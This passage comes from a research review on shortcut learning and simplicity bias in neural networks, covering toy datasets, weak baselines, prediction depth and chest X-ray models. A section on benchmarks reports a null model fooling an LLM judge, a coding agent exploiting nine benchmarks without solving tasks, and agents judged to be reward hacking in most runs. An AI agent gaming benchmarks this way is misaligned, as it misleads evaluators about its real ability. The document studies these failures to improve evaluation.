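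If the shortcut is never wrong on the training data, its excess is zero, and its total stays at 200 bits while the robust rule's stays at 2,000, however many labels there are. This happened with the stars and moons, where more images with the same layout would not have helped.

By this reasoning, Shah and colleagues' networks should eventually have stopped using the feature that was right only 95% of the time. Shah and colleagues did not measure their features in bits, so it is unclear whether the networks had too little data to switch or had enough and, contrary to the theory, still did not.

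Marty and colleagues tested their theory on a modified version of Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits. The task was to say whether a digit was 5 or higher. The images belonged to two groups, called environments. In one environment, high digits were usually red and low digits green, and in the other the colours were reversed. Three quarters of the images came from the same environment, so colour alone gave the right answer 75% of the time. The digit's shape always gave the right answer, but it was harder to learn.

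The researchers used prequential coding to estimate the description length of each rule, including versions that a network had only partly learned, and calculated the dataset size at which the totals would cross. They then trained networks on datasets of different sizes. To find the actual switching point, they shuffled one feature at a time in the test images and checked which shuffle reduced accuracy more. As predicted, the networks relied on colour when there was little data and on shape when there was more. When colour was less reliable, they switched to shape with less data.

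However, more data was not always better. In a second scenario, the two environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, so the shape rule could be right at most 85% of the time. But each image now had a "watermark" in its last column of pixels, one of 50 random patterns that occurred only in its environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the environment and then work out the label from the colour without any errors. This rule is complex, and it would fail on images from a new environment.

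The networks relied mainly on shape when they had a moderate amount of data, but switched to the watermarks when they had more. The formula explains this switch. A rule that is right 85% of the time needs about 0.61 more bits per label than a perfect one. If the watermark rule took 10,000 bits more to describe than the shape rule (again an invented figure), its total would be lower once there were more than roughly 16,400 labels. As the theory predicts, the switch took more data when there were more patterns to memorise.

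Across all settings in both scenarios, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. The results suggest that a network can have enough data to abandon a simple shortcut but too little to learn a complex, unreliable rule. Marty and colleagues therefore suggest that limiting the training data could sometimes make a model more robust. The second scenario is a problem for a warning based on simplicity, because the unreliable rule is the complex one.

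The researchers acknowledge that the theory also has limits. It compares rules that each depend on separate features, so it predicts abrupt switches, but the networks changed gradually and probably combined features along the way. In real data, many features are partly predictive and interact, so there may be no single dominant feature. The experiments covered only small networks and simple images.

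### Where the bias comes from

Ordinary training adjusts a network to reduce its errors, without explicitly rewarding functions that have short descriptions. One explanation for the bias toward simple functions is that they take up much more of the space of possible weights than complex ones do.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, an earlier version of their paper on networks with seven yes-or-no inputs, studied which functions a network computes when its weights are random. There are 2 to the power of 128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions of seven such inputs. If they were all equally likely, almost every random network would give answers that looked like coin tosses. Instead, the probability of a function f has an upper limit that falls exponentially with its complexity K(f):

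P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here *a* and *b* are constants that do not depend on the function, and *a* is positive. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so there are far more complex functions than simple ones. But each complex function is so much less likely that the two effects roughly cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a fairly simple function as a very complex one.

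This matters because many functions can fit the same training data. If a network learns the correct answers for 64 of the 128 inputs, about 2 × 10^19 functions still match those answers. A learner that picked one of them at random would do no better than chance on the other inputs. A network with a simplicity bias is much more likely to find the right function if that function is simple.

To test whether the bias was responsible, Mingard and colleagues used *tanh* units, which respond along a smooth S-shaped curve. With these units, larger starting weights weaken the bias. On simple target functions, the networks with the weaker bias made considerably more errors on unseen inputs. On very complex targets, both kinds of network did badly. Results on handwritten digits and small photographs were similar. The strongly biased networks also tended to settle on functions even simpler than the target,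 so the bias can produce an overly simple solution without a deliberate shortcut in the data.

Scimeca and colleagues found signs that simple solutions are also more abundant in larger networks. They took networks that had each learned to use one cue, changed the weights by random amounts, and trained them again. Networks that had used colour still used it after large changes, while those that had used shape, size or orientation increasingly switched to colour as the changes got larger.

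Not every network has this bias, though. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues examined untrained networks of many designs, with random weights. Networks with ReLU units almost always computed simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh or sine units, complexity rose sharply as the networks became deeper or the weights larger. Residual connections, which let information bypass a layer, kept complexity low. The number of units per layer made no difference. Because these networks were untrained, gradient descent, the usual training procedure, cannot be the only source of the bias.

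If the simplicity bias depends on a network's design, a different design might sometimes work better. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) investigated this by learning new activation functions, which determine how a unit responds to its input. They repeatedly trained a network and then adjusted the activation function to improve performance on held-out data.

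For image classification, the learned activation functions were hardly better than ReLU. But they helped considerably when a network had to predict a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, and the improved networks computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, they closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees, which often do better on such data. In one arithmetic task, networks using them learned about ten times as fast.

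Teney, Jiang and colleagues also returned to the images that combine digits and photographs, this time with ten classes. A ReLU network relied on the digits, and its accuracy was at the chance level of 10% when only the photographs were informative. An activation function optimised for the photographs made the network rely on them much more. But the researchers needed validation images with uninformative digits to find that function, so they had to know what the shortcut was. The network also went back to relying mainly on simple features with enough training.

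That reversal suggests that training also contributes to the bias. Shah and colleagues analyzed a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear feature, one slab with three bands and many columns of noise. They proved that after a short period of training, the network has large weights on the linear feature, while its weights on the slab have hardly changed from their random starting values.

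A rough explanation is that early adjustments to the slab weights largely cancel out. One class occupies the middle band of the slab and the other occupies both outer bands, so increasing a slab weight helps with examples on one side and hurts with those on the other. For the linear feature, the adjustments from all examples go in the same direction. Once the linear feature separates the classes by a wide enough margin, the loss in this experiment falls to zero, and training has no further reason to adjust the slab weights.

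### What the bias implies about a simple solution

These experiments give good reason to expect that a network will learn a shortcut if it is simple, easy to extract and almost as predictive as the intended rule. But a simple solution isn't necessarily a shortcut, because the same bias toward simplicity also helps networks find simple rules that are correct. In Mingard and colleagues' experiments, networks with a strong bias did best when the target function was simple. In Marty and colleagues' watermark scenario, the simpler rule was the one that would have kept working in a new environment.

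Simplicity bias can also cause harm without an obvious shortcut. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, found that it can widen performance gaps between groups even when the groups in a dataset are equally large, because one group's examples may be more complex for a model than another's.

Shah, Scimeca and their colleagues deliberately included simple features that could serve as shortcuts, so their results cannot show how often real datasets contain such features.

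## Should a simple solution to a hard task be distrusted?

Simplicity bias leads networks to correct rules as well as to shortcuts, so distrusting a simple solution makes sense only if correct solutions to the task are rarely simple. Researchers have given two arguments that they rarely are, one based on the history of hard problems and the other on how language works.

### The too-good-to-be-true prior

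Dagaev and colleagues propose a *too-good-to-be-true prior*, a starting assumption that a very simple solution to a hard problem is unlikely to keep working when conditions change. Object recognition is one such hard problem. The brains that do it have billions of neurons and evolved over millions of years, and engineers have worked on it for decades. The researchers reason that if a trivial solution existed, evolution or engineers would probably have found it by now.

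Dagaev and colleagues give the historical example of the perceptron, a single-layer neural network. People once had great hopes that it would master computer vision, but it did not. The researchers would be sceptical of a perceptron that succeeded at classifying medical images today, even if it did well on held-out data. They still think Occam's razor is a sensible policy in general, and want to limit it only for difficult problems.

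The argument is weakest when it assumes that a dataset is as hard as the general problem. Evolution had to produce eyes and brains that recognise objects in any light, from any angle and against any background, but a dataset might contain only frogs and ships, which are much easier to tell apart. In one of Dagaev and colleagues' own experiments, a model with no hidden layers, which only adds up weighted pixel values, correctly classified 91% of ordinary black-and-white handwritten digits. Reading handwriting in general is hard, but most of the digits in this dataset are easy to classify. A problem's long history is therefore a reason to distrust a simple solution only if the dataset includes what made the problem hard.

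### When a single word predicts the answer

In *Competency Problems* (2021), Gardner, Merrill and colleagues claim that in a language-understanding task, every correlation between a single simple feature and the label is spurious. Their reason is that the meaning of a sentence comes from how its words combine. The word "amazing" often occurs in positive film reviews, but a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone, because it can also occur in a negation or a sarcastic remark.

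They define a *competency problem* as one in which no single feature says anything about the label. If there are two labels and each feature x_i records whether a particular word is present, the condition is:

p(y | x_i) = 0.5 for every i

This condition would hold in a dataset of four equally common sentences: "It was good", "It was not good", "It was bad" and "It was not bad". Half of the sentences with "good" are positive, and so are half of the sentences with "not". To determine the sentiment, a model needs to know both the adjective and whether "not" is present.

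Real datasets rarely look like this, and Gardner and colleagues use a simple model of human bias to explain why. In the model, people collect examples from a balanced source but discard each negative example containing the word "amazing" with probability r. Positive examples then make up 1/(2 − r) of the remaining examples with that word. If r is 0.2, their share rises from 50% to 55.6%. Collecting more data in the same way does not bring it back to 50%.

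More data does make the imbalance easier to detect. The researchers use a standard statistical test, which divides the deviation from the expected share by the size of deviation that chance would typically produce:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here p̂ is the observed share, p₀ is the expected share, and n is how often the word occurs. A share of 55.6% could easily be chance if the word occurs 100 times (z = 1.1), but not if it occurs 10,000 times (z = 11).

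Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis. The task is to decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The test flagged a very large number of the 28,000 words in the vocabulary, including common words with only a slight imbalance.

These imbalances also seemed to affect a model trained on SNLI. When the researchers gave it a single word as input, it assigned a label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words most associated with that label than for the 50 least associated. They caution that one-word inputs are very unnatural and may not show how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

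### Pizza and "amazing"

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, accepts that context can change what a word contributes, but argues that these correlations don't all have the same status. His example is the sentence "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers in a dataset happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label, and both correlations are spurious by Gardner and colleagues' definition.

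However, other reviewers might well dislike pizza, while it is hard to imagine a reviewer using "amazing" as a criticism. Replacing "pizza" can give "the movie was amazing", which is still positive, but replacing "amazing" can give "the pizza was greasy", which is not. Eisenstein describes the label as *counterfactually invariant* to the subject of the sentence, because changing only the subject leaves the label the same. A correlation between the label and a word like "pizza" is particularly likely to break down in a new setting.

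He also shows that words can predict labels even when people collect the data without bias. Suppose 10% of positive reviews say something like "not bad", 10% of negative reviews say something like "not good", and the rest use no negation. A favourable adjective then appears in 90% of the positive reviews and 10% of the negative ones. It would be uninformative only if half of all reviews used negation, as in the four-sentence dataset above. With a larger vocabulary and grammar, many more such balances would have to hold at once, so almost no natural dataset could meet the condition.

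Individual words can still matter when the condition is met. In the balanced dataset, neither "not" nor "good" predicts the label on its own, but adding or removing either can change it. Eisenstein concludes that an informative feature is a necessary but not sufficient sign of a spurious correlation in the causal sense, and that identifying the harmful ones requires knowledge of the subject.

In *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (2022), Friedman, Wettig and Chen searched a collection of IMDb film reviews for phrases that predict whether a review is positive or negative. Low ratings such as "4/10" occurred in 429 reviews, 97% of them negative. A group of names that included the actor Steven Seagal occurred in 174 reviews, 96% of them negative. The two predict the label about equally well. But a rating of 4/10 expresses the reviewer's opinion, so a rule based on it would probably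 continue to work wherever reviewers give ratings. A rule based on Seagal's name would misclassify positive reviews of his films.

Gardner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They acknowledged that "amazing" is a useful feature if the only goal is to classify reviews accurately. In a separate grammar dataset, they also found strong correlations that they did not consider artifacts. The task was to decide whether a phrase such as "of Paris" belongs to the verb or the noun before it. After the verb "have", a phrase with "of" almost always belongs to the noun, as in "have a photo of Paris", because English grammar allows almost nothing else.

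The claim that every simple correlation is spurious is too strong as a general statement about which rules will fail in new conditions. But if a dataset is meant to test whether a model can combine words into a meaning, and single words are enough to predict the labels, a high score does not show that the model has this ability. This argument and Dagaev and colleagues' prior both give a good reason to examine a dataset that has an unexpectedly simple solution, but neither establishes that the solution is wrong.

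### Comparing a weak network with a strong one

Researchers can check a dataset for shortcuts by training a deliberately weak model on it. If a model too limited to perform the task does almost as well as a strong one, the data probably contain a shortcut, and the strong model may have learned it too.

Dagaev and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits whose colour was a clue to the digit. Their weak network was the model without hidden layers, and their strong one was ResNet-56, a 56-layer image network. On coloured test images, the weak network's accuracy was 0.970 and the strong one's was 0.999. On digits without the colour clue, accuracy fell to 0.617 for the weak network and 0.384 for the strong one, so the more capable model depended more heavily on the shortcut.

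They repeated the comparison on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They gave each class its own artistic style, so that texture alone identified the class. This time the weak network had a single layer of simple filters before its output layer, and the strong one had ten layers. Networks trained on the stylised images scored 0.007 and 0.005 on ordinary photographs, about what random guessing would achieve.

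The researchers also trained both kinds of network on the ordinary versions of the two datasets. In the table, each network's test images come from the same version as its training images.

| Dataset | Shortcut added | Weak network | Strong network | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Yes | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.029 |
| Ordinary digits | No | 0.908 | 0.996 | 0.088 |
| Stylised Tiny ImageNet | Yes | 0.701 | 0.880 | 0.179 |
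| Ordinary Tiny ImageNet | No | 0.085 | 0.414 | 0.329 |

Within each dataset, adding a shortcut made the gap smaller, as expected. But no single threshold separates the versions with a shortcut from those without one across datasets. Treating any gap below 0.2 as suspicious would flag the stylised photographs, which have a shortcut, but also the ordinary digits, which don't. Lowering the threshold enough to clear the digits would also clear the photographs.

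The weak network's score is more revealing for the photographs. It sorted 200 kinds of object with 70% accuracy, which a network with so few layers should not be able to do, and it scored less than 9% on the ordinary photographs. But researchers often have only one version of a dataset, so they have to judge for themselves how well a weak model should do.

### Using the weak network to correct the strong one

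A weak network can also help find the individual images that contain a shortcut. Dagaev and colleagues tested this on each of the 45 possible pairs of CIFAR-10's ten classes. For each pair, they added a shortcut to a random 30% of the training images. In one version, the shortcut was a three-pixel line in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. In the other version, it was a barely visible noise pattern over the whole image.

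They first trained a weak network, then gave each training image a weight:

w = 1 − p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the weak network assigned to the correct label. An image that it classified correctly with 98% confidence received a weight of 0.02, while one at 60% received 0.40 and counted 20 times as much. Finally, they trained the strong network with these weights, so images that were easy for the weak network had less influence on the strong one.

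After ordinary training, the strong network did very well when the added line or noise matched the class and poorly when the researchers switched it to the opposite class. After weighted training, its accuracy was similarly high whether the shortcut was helpful, misleading or absent. Weighted training worked for both kinds of shortcut and for two different strong networks.

The researchers then tested whether an image's weight could be used to identify shortcuts. Using only the weight, a simple classifier predicted whether an image contained the line with 91.5% accuracy, and whether it contained the noise with 90.4% accuracy. With weights from a strong network, accuracy was 70.0% for both, no better than always answering "no shortcut", because 70% of the images had none. The strong network had learned to classify images both with and without shortcuts, so its confidence did not distinguish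 them.

The benefit was generally smaller for pairs of classes that were easy to tell apart, such as frogs and ships. Dagaev and colleagues suggest that the weak network may have learned some real differences between these classes, so the weights also suppressed useful images. They know of no simple way to choose a network that is weak enough to learn only the shortcut. The method also needs some images without the shortcut. If every image had contained the red or blue line, just as every star in the toy dataset sat in a star corner, the weights would presumably have been low everywhere and would not have pushed the strong network to learn anything else.

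### Weak baselines for language models

For language tasks, researchers often weaken a model by hiding part of the input. A *partial-input baseline* for SNLI receives only the hypothesis, so it should be unable to tell whether the premise implies it. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) reports that such a model was right 70% of the time, compared with 91% for a model given both sentences. Guessing would give about 33%, since the three labels are roughly equally common. The people who wrote the hypotheses had apparently used different words for different labels.

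Another option is to ignore word order and meaning. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans* (2024), Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the answers to 19 multiple-choice language model benchmarks from simple properties of the questions, such as counts of single words and word pairs, or readability scores.

Because the benchmarks have different numbers of possible answers, the researchers measured success with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. If there are two equally likely answers, a kappa of 0.2 corresponds to 60% accuracy and 0.6 to 80%. The classifiers exceeded 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks and 0.6 on two of those, one about corporate lobbying and one about spatial reasoning. The classifiers could not reason about law or space, so they must have predicted many of the answers from something in the wording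 of the questions.

Open-ended answers can't be checked against a fixed label, so many chat benchmarks use a language model as the judge. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a "null model", a program that gives the same irrelevant response to every request. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 86.5% after the benchmark's correction for length, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time. It also roughly matched or beat the best verified models on two other chat benchmarks.

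A shortcut can be extremely simple to carry out and still be hard to discover. The null model does nothing that resembles the task, but finding its response took deliberate work. When the researchers wrote persuasive, self-praising texts, the judge preferred them less than 1% of the time. Anyone who had tried only these obvious constant responses would have concluded that the benchmark was safe.

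### Agents that do nothing

An equivalent baseline for an agent is to take no action. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested such an agent on τ-bench, where agents handle customer requests under a company's rules. It returned empty responses and passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

Some of the requests are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse them, which leaves the booking database unchanged. Because the grader checks the database, it cannot distinguish an agent that read the rules and refused from one that never read anything.

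Zhu and colleagues distinguish two ways such a benchmark can go wrong. It lacks *task validity* if an agent can succeed without the ability being tested, or fail despite having it. It lacks *outcome validity* if the grader's result does not match whether the agent succeeded. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks they examined, seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity.

A do-nothing agent reveals only flaws that inaction can exploit. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead had a capable coding agent search ten benchmarks for flaws. It found ways to get near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks.

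More recent work has found weak baselines that beat strong models at *failure attribution*, the task of finding the step at which an agent's run went wrong. This normally requires comparing steps. For example, if an agent says a book is ready to be put away, the mistake is clear only if an earlier step shows that the book is not there. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, built a classifier that uses the words of one step at a time and never compares steps. It found the faulty step in all 311 runs of one agent system and in 95% of 3,276 runs of another. GPT-4.1, which could read the whole run, found it in only 59% of the 311 runs.

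That benchmark's developers had produced the errors artificially, by giving the agent an extra instruction at one step. The wording of the reasoning at that step evidently differed enough to reveal the error. In 310 of the 311 runs in the smaller set, the error could also be located without reading the text, because the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the faulty step. This was a side effect of how the developers had resumed the runs.

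In other cases, the labels are the problem. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that only 11.1% of failures on τ-bench have a decisive step that can be verified by replaying the run. For the rest, the label follows a convention and does not identify a cause. Where most failures are of this kind, the labelled step is almost always the one at which the agent gives up, so a rule that always picks the last step almost always matches the label. When the researchers counted only failures with a verified step, rules based on position did little better than chance.

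### What a weak model's success leaves open

A weak model's success proves that a high score is possible without the intended ability, but it does not show how a strong model got its score. Srikanth and Rudinger compare this to a person learning a task from examples that contain giveaways. A person who can't see the relevant context has to rely on the giveaways, but the same person might learn to do the task properly if given all the information.

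To find out what the models did, the researchers took sentence pairs that a partial-input or word-counting model had classified correctly and rewrote the context so that the right answer changed. They left the sentence with the giveaway unchanged, so a model that relied only on that sentence would keep its old answer and get every rewritten example wrong. The 600 examples came from SNLI and a related dataset and covered eight kinds of change from one label to another. The full model was right between 75% and 90% of the time for seven of these, but only 42% of the time when the answer changed from neutral to implied. It was clearly using the context, though probably not always.

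Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated a similar check on ten datasets in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They replaced one part of the input, such as the premise, with the same part of another example chosen at random. The two parts were then unrelated, so a model that used both should have changed its answer.

The success of a partial-input baseline was a poor predictor of how often the full model changed its answers. On MNLI, another set of premises and hypotheses, the baselines scored roughly 20 to 30 percentage points above always choosing the most common label, and the full models changed their answers only 47% to 82% of the time. On the reading-comprehension datasets, the baselines had a larger advantage, 32 to 71 points, but the full models changed their answers more than 95% of the time. Where the baselines had an advantage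 of less than 10 points, most of the full models were attentive, so a low baseline score may be more informative than a high one.

Elazar and colleagues also added mismatched pairs to the training data for one MNLI model. The share of answers that changed in the swap test rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while accuracy on the ordinary test set stayed at 89.3%. The model had become much more sensitive to the premise, but its benchmark score did not reflect this. However, a model that only counted how many words the two sentences share would also pass the swap test, because random sentences rarely share many words.

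A strong model's use of a cue may depend on whether it had a chance to learn the cue in training. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained their word-counting classifiers on labelled examples from each benchmark, which a language model may never have seen. They found that models from some companies, including OpenAI and Meta, did somewhat better on the questions the classifiers answered correctly. But those questions might have been easier, and the researchers call their evidence inconclusive.

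Xu and Gao's experiment gives a clearer answer. They compared models that had received no training on the benchmark with models fine-tuned on its labels. They then added plausible reasoning after the faulty step, so that the error was no longer where the reasoning stopped. Without that training, GPT-4.1 lost 4 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. When either model had correctly chosen the old stopping point, it never switched to the new one. The fine-tuned models, which had scored between 99.7% and 100%, lost between 31 and 99 points. The added text made the task slightly harder, since the one-step classifier, which could not see where the reasoning stopped, lost 9 points, but this explains only a small part of the larger losses.

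The weak classifier did equally well in both cases, but only the fine-tuned models depended on the stopping point. Anyone choosing between the models by their original scores would have picked the fine-tuned ones, which relied on the shortcut.

Agents do not always use an available shortcut. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven leading agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts and judged 57.1% of the runs to be reward hacking, so the existence of a working shortcut does not show that a particular run used it. In τ-bench, the GPT-4o agent cannot have followed the do-nothing strategy on every airline task, because it would then have passed 38% of them instead of 35%.

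Even identical scores are weak evidence that two models work in the same way. On a second failure-attribution benchmark, Xu and Gao found that GPT-4.1 and a classifier that saw only the words of the current step each correctly attributed 82 of 163 failures. Under Dagaev and colleagues' test, this would be a clear warning. But only 36 failures were attributed correctly by both models, fewer than the 41 or so expected if their successes were unrelated. The classifier did better on artificially inserted errors, while GPT-4.1 did much better on mistakes agents had made on their own, getting 55% right compared with the classifier's 20%. The totals were equal only because of the proportions in which the benchmark happened to contain the two kinds of error. Comparing answers case by case is therefore more informative than comparing totals, and it takes almost no extra work once both models have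 run.

### When the weak model fails

A dataset can contain shortcuts even if a weak model does badly on it. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber constructed a version of SNLI with a code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. The two code words together determined the label, but neither alone gave any information about it, so only a model that saw both sentences could use the code. Such a model could reach perfect accuracy without understanding either sentence.

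An extreme version contained only the code words. No single word in it predicts the label, so it meets a three-label version of Gardner and colleagues' condition for a competency problem. But anyone could solve it with a table of nine word pairs.

Feng and colleagues also found a less artificial example in the original SNLI. A model given only the hypothesis was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, solving about 15% of the examples the first model had got wrong. For instance, the word "camera" helped the model correctly classify "The young boy is crying" as contradicting the premise, apparently because children who face a camera in this dataset are usually smiling. A person would not consider one noun enough to settle the question. The hypothesis-only model missed this shortcut because it was not given the premise, but a stronger model trained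 on both sentences could still have learned it.

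## Do shortcuts show up in early layers and early in training?

A separate weak network can miss a shortcut too complex for it to learn. Researchers can also examine the early layers of the strong network, which have done only part of the computation. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, reason that early layers mostly pick up easy features, and that networks learn easy features first. If the network's answers to a hard question stop changing within a few layers, or within the first pass through the training data, the network may be using a shortcut.

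### The layer where an answer settles

Prediction depth is the layer at which a network's implied answer settles. Only the last layer outputs an answer, so Murali and colleagues inferred the others with nearest-neighbour classifiers:

1. Run a sample of the training images through the network and record the activity each one produces at every layer, called its embedding.
2. Run the image in question through the network and find the 29 recorded images with the most similar embeddings at each layer.
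3. Take the most common label among those 29 as the implied answer at that layer.
4. Find the earliest layer whose implied answer matches that of every later layer.

If f_k(x) is the implied answer for input x at layer k, the prediction depth is:

PD(x) = min { k : f_k(x) = f_i(x) for all i > k }

For example, if the implied answers in a six-layer network are cat, dog, cat, cat, cat and cat, the prediction depth is 3. Layer 1 doesn't count, because the answer changed at layer 2. In tasks with two classes, the researchers treated the depth as undefined if the vote was nearly even in any of the last three layers, which often happens early in training.

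A low depth means that images with the same label already look alike at an early layer. As with a probe, this doesn't prove that the later layers use whatever makes the images look alike.

### What a limited model can extract

Murali and colleagues connect prediction depth with *V-usable information*, the amount of information about the label that a model of limited power can extract from the input. V stands for the allowed family of models, such as convolutional networks of a certain size. Ordinary mutual information does not limit the model's power. Encrypting a set of X-rays would not change their mutual information with the diagnoses, because unlimited computing power could reverse the encryption. But an ordinary network could no longer extract that information.

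To estimate usable information, researchers train one model on the real inputs and another on blank inputs, from which it can learn only how common each label is. The usable information in one example is the number of bits that the real input saves:

log2 p(y | x) − log2 p(y | blank)

When two labels are equally common, the blank-input model gives the correct one a probability of 0.5. If the other model gives the correct label 0.9, the example contains about 0.85 bits of usable information. If the other model gives it 0.25, the value is −1 bit. The average over all examples is the usable information in the dataset.

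Murali and colleagues argue that if a model's answers settle at a much earlier layer for one dataset than for another, the first dataset has more usable information. Their proof assumes that the information available to a nearest-neighbour classifier grows by a limited amount at each layer. It applies only when the difference in depth is large, so it does not rank datasets whose answers settle at similar depths.

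### Easy and hard shortcuts

Murali and colleagues tested whether difficulty affects which feature a network uses. They stacked two small images, with the core feature below and the spurious feature above. Both predicted the label perfectly in training. They then blanked out the upper image and measured accuracy on the core feature alone. The table gives averages over four runs of ResNet-18, a common image network, with the mean prediction depth of each kind of image in brackets.

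| Core feature | Spurious feature | Accuracy on core feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (3.9) | Photographs (6.8) | 98.95% |
| Clothing (3.9) | Digits (2.2) | 50.75% |
| Japanese characters (5) | Photographs (6.8) | 98.30% |
| Japanese characters (5) | Digits (2.2) | 50.48% |
| Digits (2.2) | Photographs (6.8) | 99.5% |
| Digits (2.2) | Characters with a white patch (1.1) | 68.78% |

The networks relied on the core image when the spurious image was harder. When the spurious image was easier, accuracy usually fell to about 50%, which is chance for two classes. Accuracy on ordinary held-out images was about 99% or higher in every case, so it did not reveal the difference.

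The last row is an exception. The spurious feature was easier, but accuracy averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The two depths differ by only about 1, and the researchers found that networks with different random starts chose different features. Prediction depth therefore seems to be a good guide only when the two depths are far apart.

In another experiment, they added a white patch to handwritten Japanese characters from ten classes, placing it in a different position for each class. The mean prediction depth fell from 5.25 to 1.06. A network trained with the patch got about 8% of clean images right, compared with about 98% for a network trained without it.

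Removing an artifact can also make answers settle in later layers. Murali and colleagues trained a network on photographs in which 90% of the cows stood on grass and 90% of the birds were on water. Many answers settled at the first layer, and accuracy was 59.9% when the backgrounds were swapped. After they balanced the backgrounds in the training data, answers settled later and accuracy rose to 80.2%.

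### Early peaks in X-ray models

Murali and colleagues also looked for early peaks, which are layers near the input where many answers settle. They trained one network to detect COVID-19 and another to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. In both datasets, most of the healthy and diseased scans came from different sources, so each network could use signs of the source as a shortcut. Both networks had a very high peak within the first four layers. Heat maps of the image regions that mattered at layer 4 highlighted areas outside the lungs, although both diseases mainly affect the lungs.

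A more realistic test used scans from a single collection, and the task was to detect a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray. A network can therefore recognise many cases by the drain, which is little help with patients who have not yet been treated.

The answers were less concentrated in the early layers this time, but there were still suspicious peaks. Heat maps showed that the early layers responded to drains and other irrelevant marks. The researchers then measured the network's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random diseased scan above a random healthy one. Using the same healthy patients for both comparisons, they found an AUC of 0.94 for diseased patients with drains and 0.74 for those without. Collapsed lungs without drains may also be smaller and harder to see, so the drains may not explain the whole gap.

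After the first epoch (one pass through the training data), the network had peaks at layers 4, 40 and 88. The peaks at layers 4 and 40 hardly changed during the rest of training, but the peak at layer 88 grew as the network learned the harder scans. A group of small, separately trained networks detected simpler marks in the same scans but missed the drains.

We can't tell from these experiments how often an early peak would be a false alarm. Ordinary handwritten digits, with no shortcut added, have a mean depth of only 2.2. An early peak is suspicious only if the task should need more layers, and for the X-rays the researchers judged this by how hard the diagnoses are for people.

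### Do only easier features cause harm?

Murali and colleagues conclude that a spurious feature is harmful only if it is easier to learn than the core feature. This follows partly from their formal definition, which counts a feature as harmful to a model if breaking its connection with the label would make the label harder for that model to predict. The definition concerns the difficulty of the training task and does not mention accuracy under new conditions.

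The stacked images are separate evidence that easier features reduce accuracy. But both images were perfectly reliable in training, so a network that used the easier one could predict the labels without learning the other. If the core feature is less reliable, a complex shortcut can also cause harm, as happened when Marty and colleagues' networks had enough data to memorise watermarks. Such a shortcut adds usable information because it predicts labels that the core feature gets wrong, but it does not necessarily make the answers settle any earlier. The two measures of difficulty could therefore give conflicting results about whether the shortcut is harmful.

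A spurious feature can also interfere with learning without being much simpler than the core feature. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained networks on strings of +1s and −1s. The core feature was the product of one group of numbers in the string, and the spurious feature was the product of another, usually smaller, group. Larger groups make both features harder to learn. The networks learned the core feature considerably more slowly even when the spurious feature was almost as complex.

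Their analysis gives a reason. Suppose the two features agree in a share λ of the training examples, and part of the network has already learned to make the best use of the spurious feature. The training signal for the core feature then falls to this fraction of its normal strength:

4λ(1 − λ)

The fraction is 36% if the features agree 90% of the time, and about 4% if they agree 99%. Most examples already have a low loss because of the spurious feature, so they do little to strengthen the core feature. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the networks learned the core feature completely, even at 99% agreement. With limited data, the delay made them less robust.

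### Shortcuts spread across the network

If shortcuts belonged to the early layers, retraining those layers might be enough to remove them. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, found no single part of a network that was responsible. They divided four kinds of image network into six blocks of layers and trained some blocks on clean images and others on images with a shortcut. They then measured two effects on clean test images:

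- *Encoding* is the extent to which certain blocks make the shortcut easier for the rest of the network to use. To measure it, the researchers trained those blocks on clean data and the rest on shortcut data, then checked how far the error fell below that of a network trained entirely on shortcut data.
- *Forgetting* is the loss of useful information about the core feature. The researchers trained certain blocks on shortcut data and the rest on clean data, then checked how much of the extra error remained.

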